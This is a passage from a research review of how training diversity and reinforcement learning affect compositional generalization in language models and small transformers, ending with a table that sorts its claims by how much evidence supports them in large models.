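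Part of this difference may come from length, since one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. If mistakes at each step were independent, the three scores would correspond to about 47%, 62% and 81% accuracy per step. Three-step problems also provide more practice with the skills than the same number of one-step problems. Still, reinforcement learning seems to teach more than how to get through longer problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model also succeeded with expression structures absent from training, although it remained weak on some lopsided structures.

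Kong and colleagues also tried leaving 4 of the 24 skills out of the worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on new three-step combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when the solutions covered every skill. Reinforcement learning included all the skills in both cases, and accuracy on practised combinations hardly differed. In another experiment, they removed eight skills from reinforcement learning. Adding them back as isolated exercises did not help much with longer problems, but adding back combinations that contained them did.

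*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks involve inserting and deleting items in data structures such as arrays and search trees. Reinforcement learning on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on mixed sequences improved performance on them considerably, and models trained this way did about as well on single operations as those trained only on single operations.

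These experiments support claims about training data, but they provide no direct evidence about internal representations, because both teams examined only what the models wrote. Kong and colleagues infer from a model's accuracy that it has separated its modules. They also compared solutions to 643 mathematics problems written by two versions of Qwen3-4B, and found that the version with more reinforcement learning used more varied short sequences of skills. This comparison also covers only written output, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

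### Varying the range of tasks

No one seems to have varied the range of tasks in a large language model's training and then measured both its task representations and its success on held-out combinations. The closest experiments use small transformers trained from scratch.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition and multiplication, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the number of tasks rose, the R² of a linear readout for properties that were not the target of any training task rose from 0.200 to 0.371. In a parallel experiment with permutations, R² rose only from 0.207 to 0.301, and an untrained network scored 0.215.

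How well the networks learned a new task depended more on which tasks they had practised than on how many. After 20 examples of finding the number before a given one, the network trained on eight tasks was 72% accurate, while the one trained on four was below 1%. The eight tasks included finding the number after a given one, and without that task accuracy fell to 17%. The network trained on 16 tasks had also practised finding the number after, but it reached only 21%, or 36% with twice as much training.

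These results loosely resemble the separate roles that Zhang and colleagues assign to richness and connectivity. But codes can be readable without being separate from one another, and learning a new task from examples is a different test from handling a new combination of familiar parts.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closer to testing new combinations. Its networks answered geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are, without receiving the coordinates. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar codes than networks trained on one, even if they had no tasks in common. The codes of a network trained on all seven tasks formed a recognisable world map.

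Park then added 100 invented cities and trained the seven-task network to use them mainly in one task. Training on angles also helped the network use the new cities in its other tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. Varied training had given the network well-organised codes for familiar cities, but new cities did not automatically join them. This fits McCoy and colleagues' proposal, although the unfamiliar item here was a new part and not only a new pairing.

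Moisio and colleagues studied small transformers that translate sentences into logical formulas. Training included phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test used them as subjects. Accuracy was 0%, even though simpler phrases appeared in both positions during training. Adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" in both positions raised accuracy to 32%, but adding them only as subjects left it at 0.2%. In a related experiment, adding 60% more sentences of the existing kinds did not help. Having simpler phrases connect the two positions was therefore not enough, and the networks needed training on more kinds of phrase in both.

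A larger model may not overcome a lack of variety in its training data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that language models trained on text with little diversity failed to recall facts in unfamiliar sentence templates, and that greater model capacity alone did not fix this. In visual recognition, *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that more varied training data raised accuracy on new combinations of attributes by up to 89 percentage points, and that data in which the attributes depended less on each other tended to produce more parallel codes.

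### Which claims have evidence at scale

| Claim from small networks | Evidence from large pretrained models |
|---|---|
| Networks can have compositional codes | Good evidence from seven language models, and mixed evidence from CLIP and DINO, whose codes are close to additive for only some features |
| Networks use these codes | Good causal evidence from GPT-OSS on six tasks |
| Separate codes accompany success on new combinations | A correlation in text-to-image generators, with unknown training coverage |
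| Coverage of the parts matters | Behavioural evidence from an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Practising parts together helps more than practising them alone | Behavioural evidence from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Richer training produces separate codes | None that isolates richness |
| Connected training tasks produce or align the codes | None that isolates connectivity |
| Initial weights determine whether a network learns parts or whole combinations | None |

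The last three claims concern where compositional codes come from. All seven models that McCoy and colleagues examined had enormously varied training. Without a similar model trained on less varied data for comparison, we can't tell whether that variety produced the models' compositional codes. The models also differ from one another in size, design and data all at once.

Training several large models from scratch on different sets of tasks would be expensive. A cheaper option is to combine the methods of Kong and McCoy and their colleagues. Researchers could teach copies of one pretrained model the same invented skills, separately varying how many combinations of skills each copy is trained on and how those combinations overlap. They could then fit the formula to each copy's codes for the combinations left out. This experiment would test how a pretrained model adds new skills to its existing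 codes, but not how those codes first formed.
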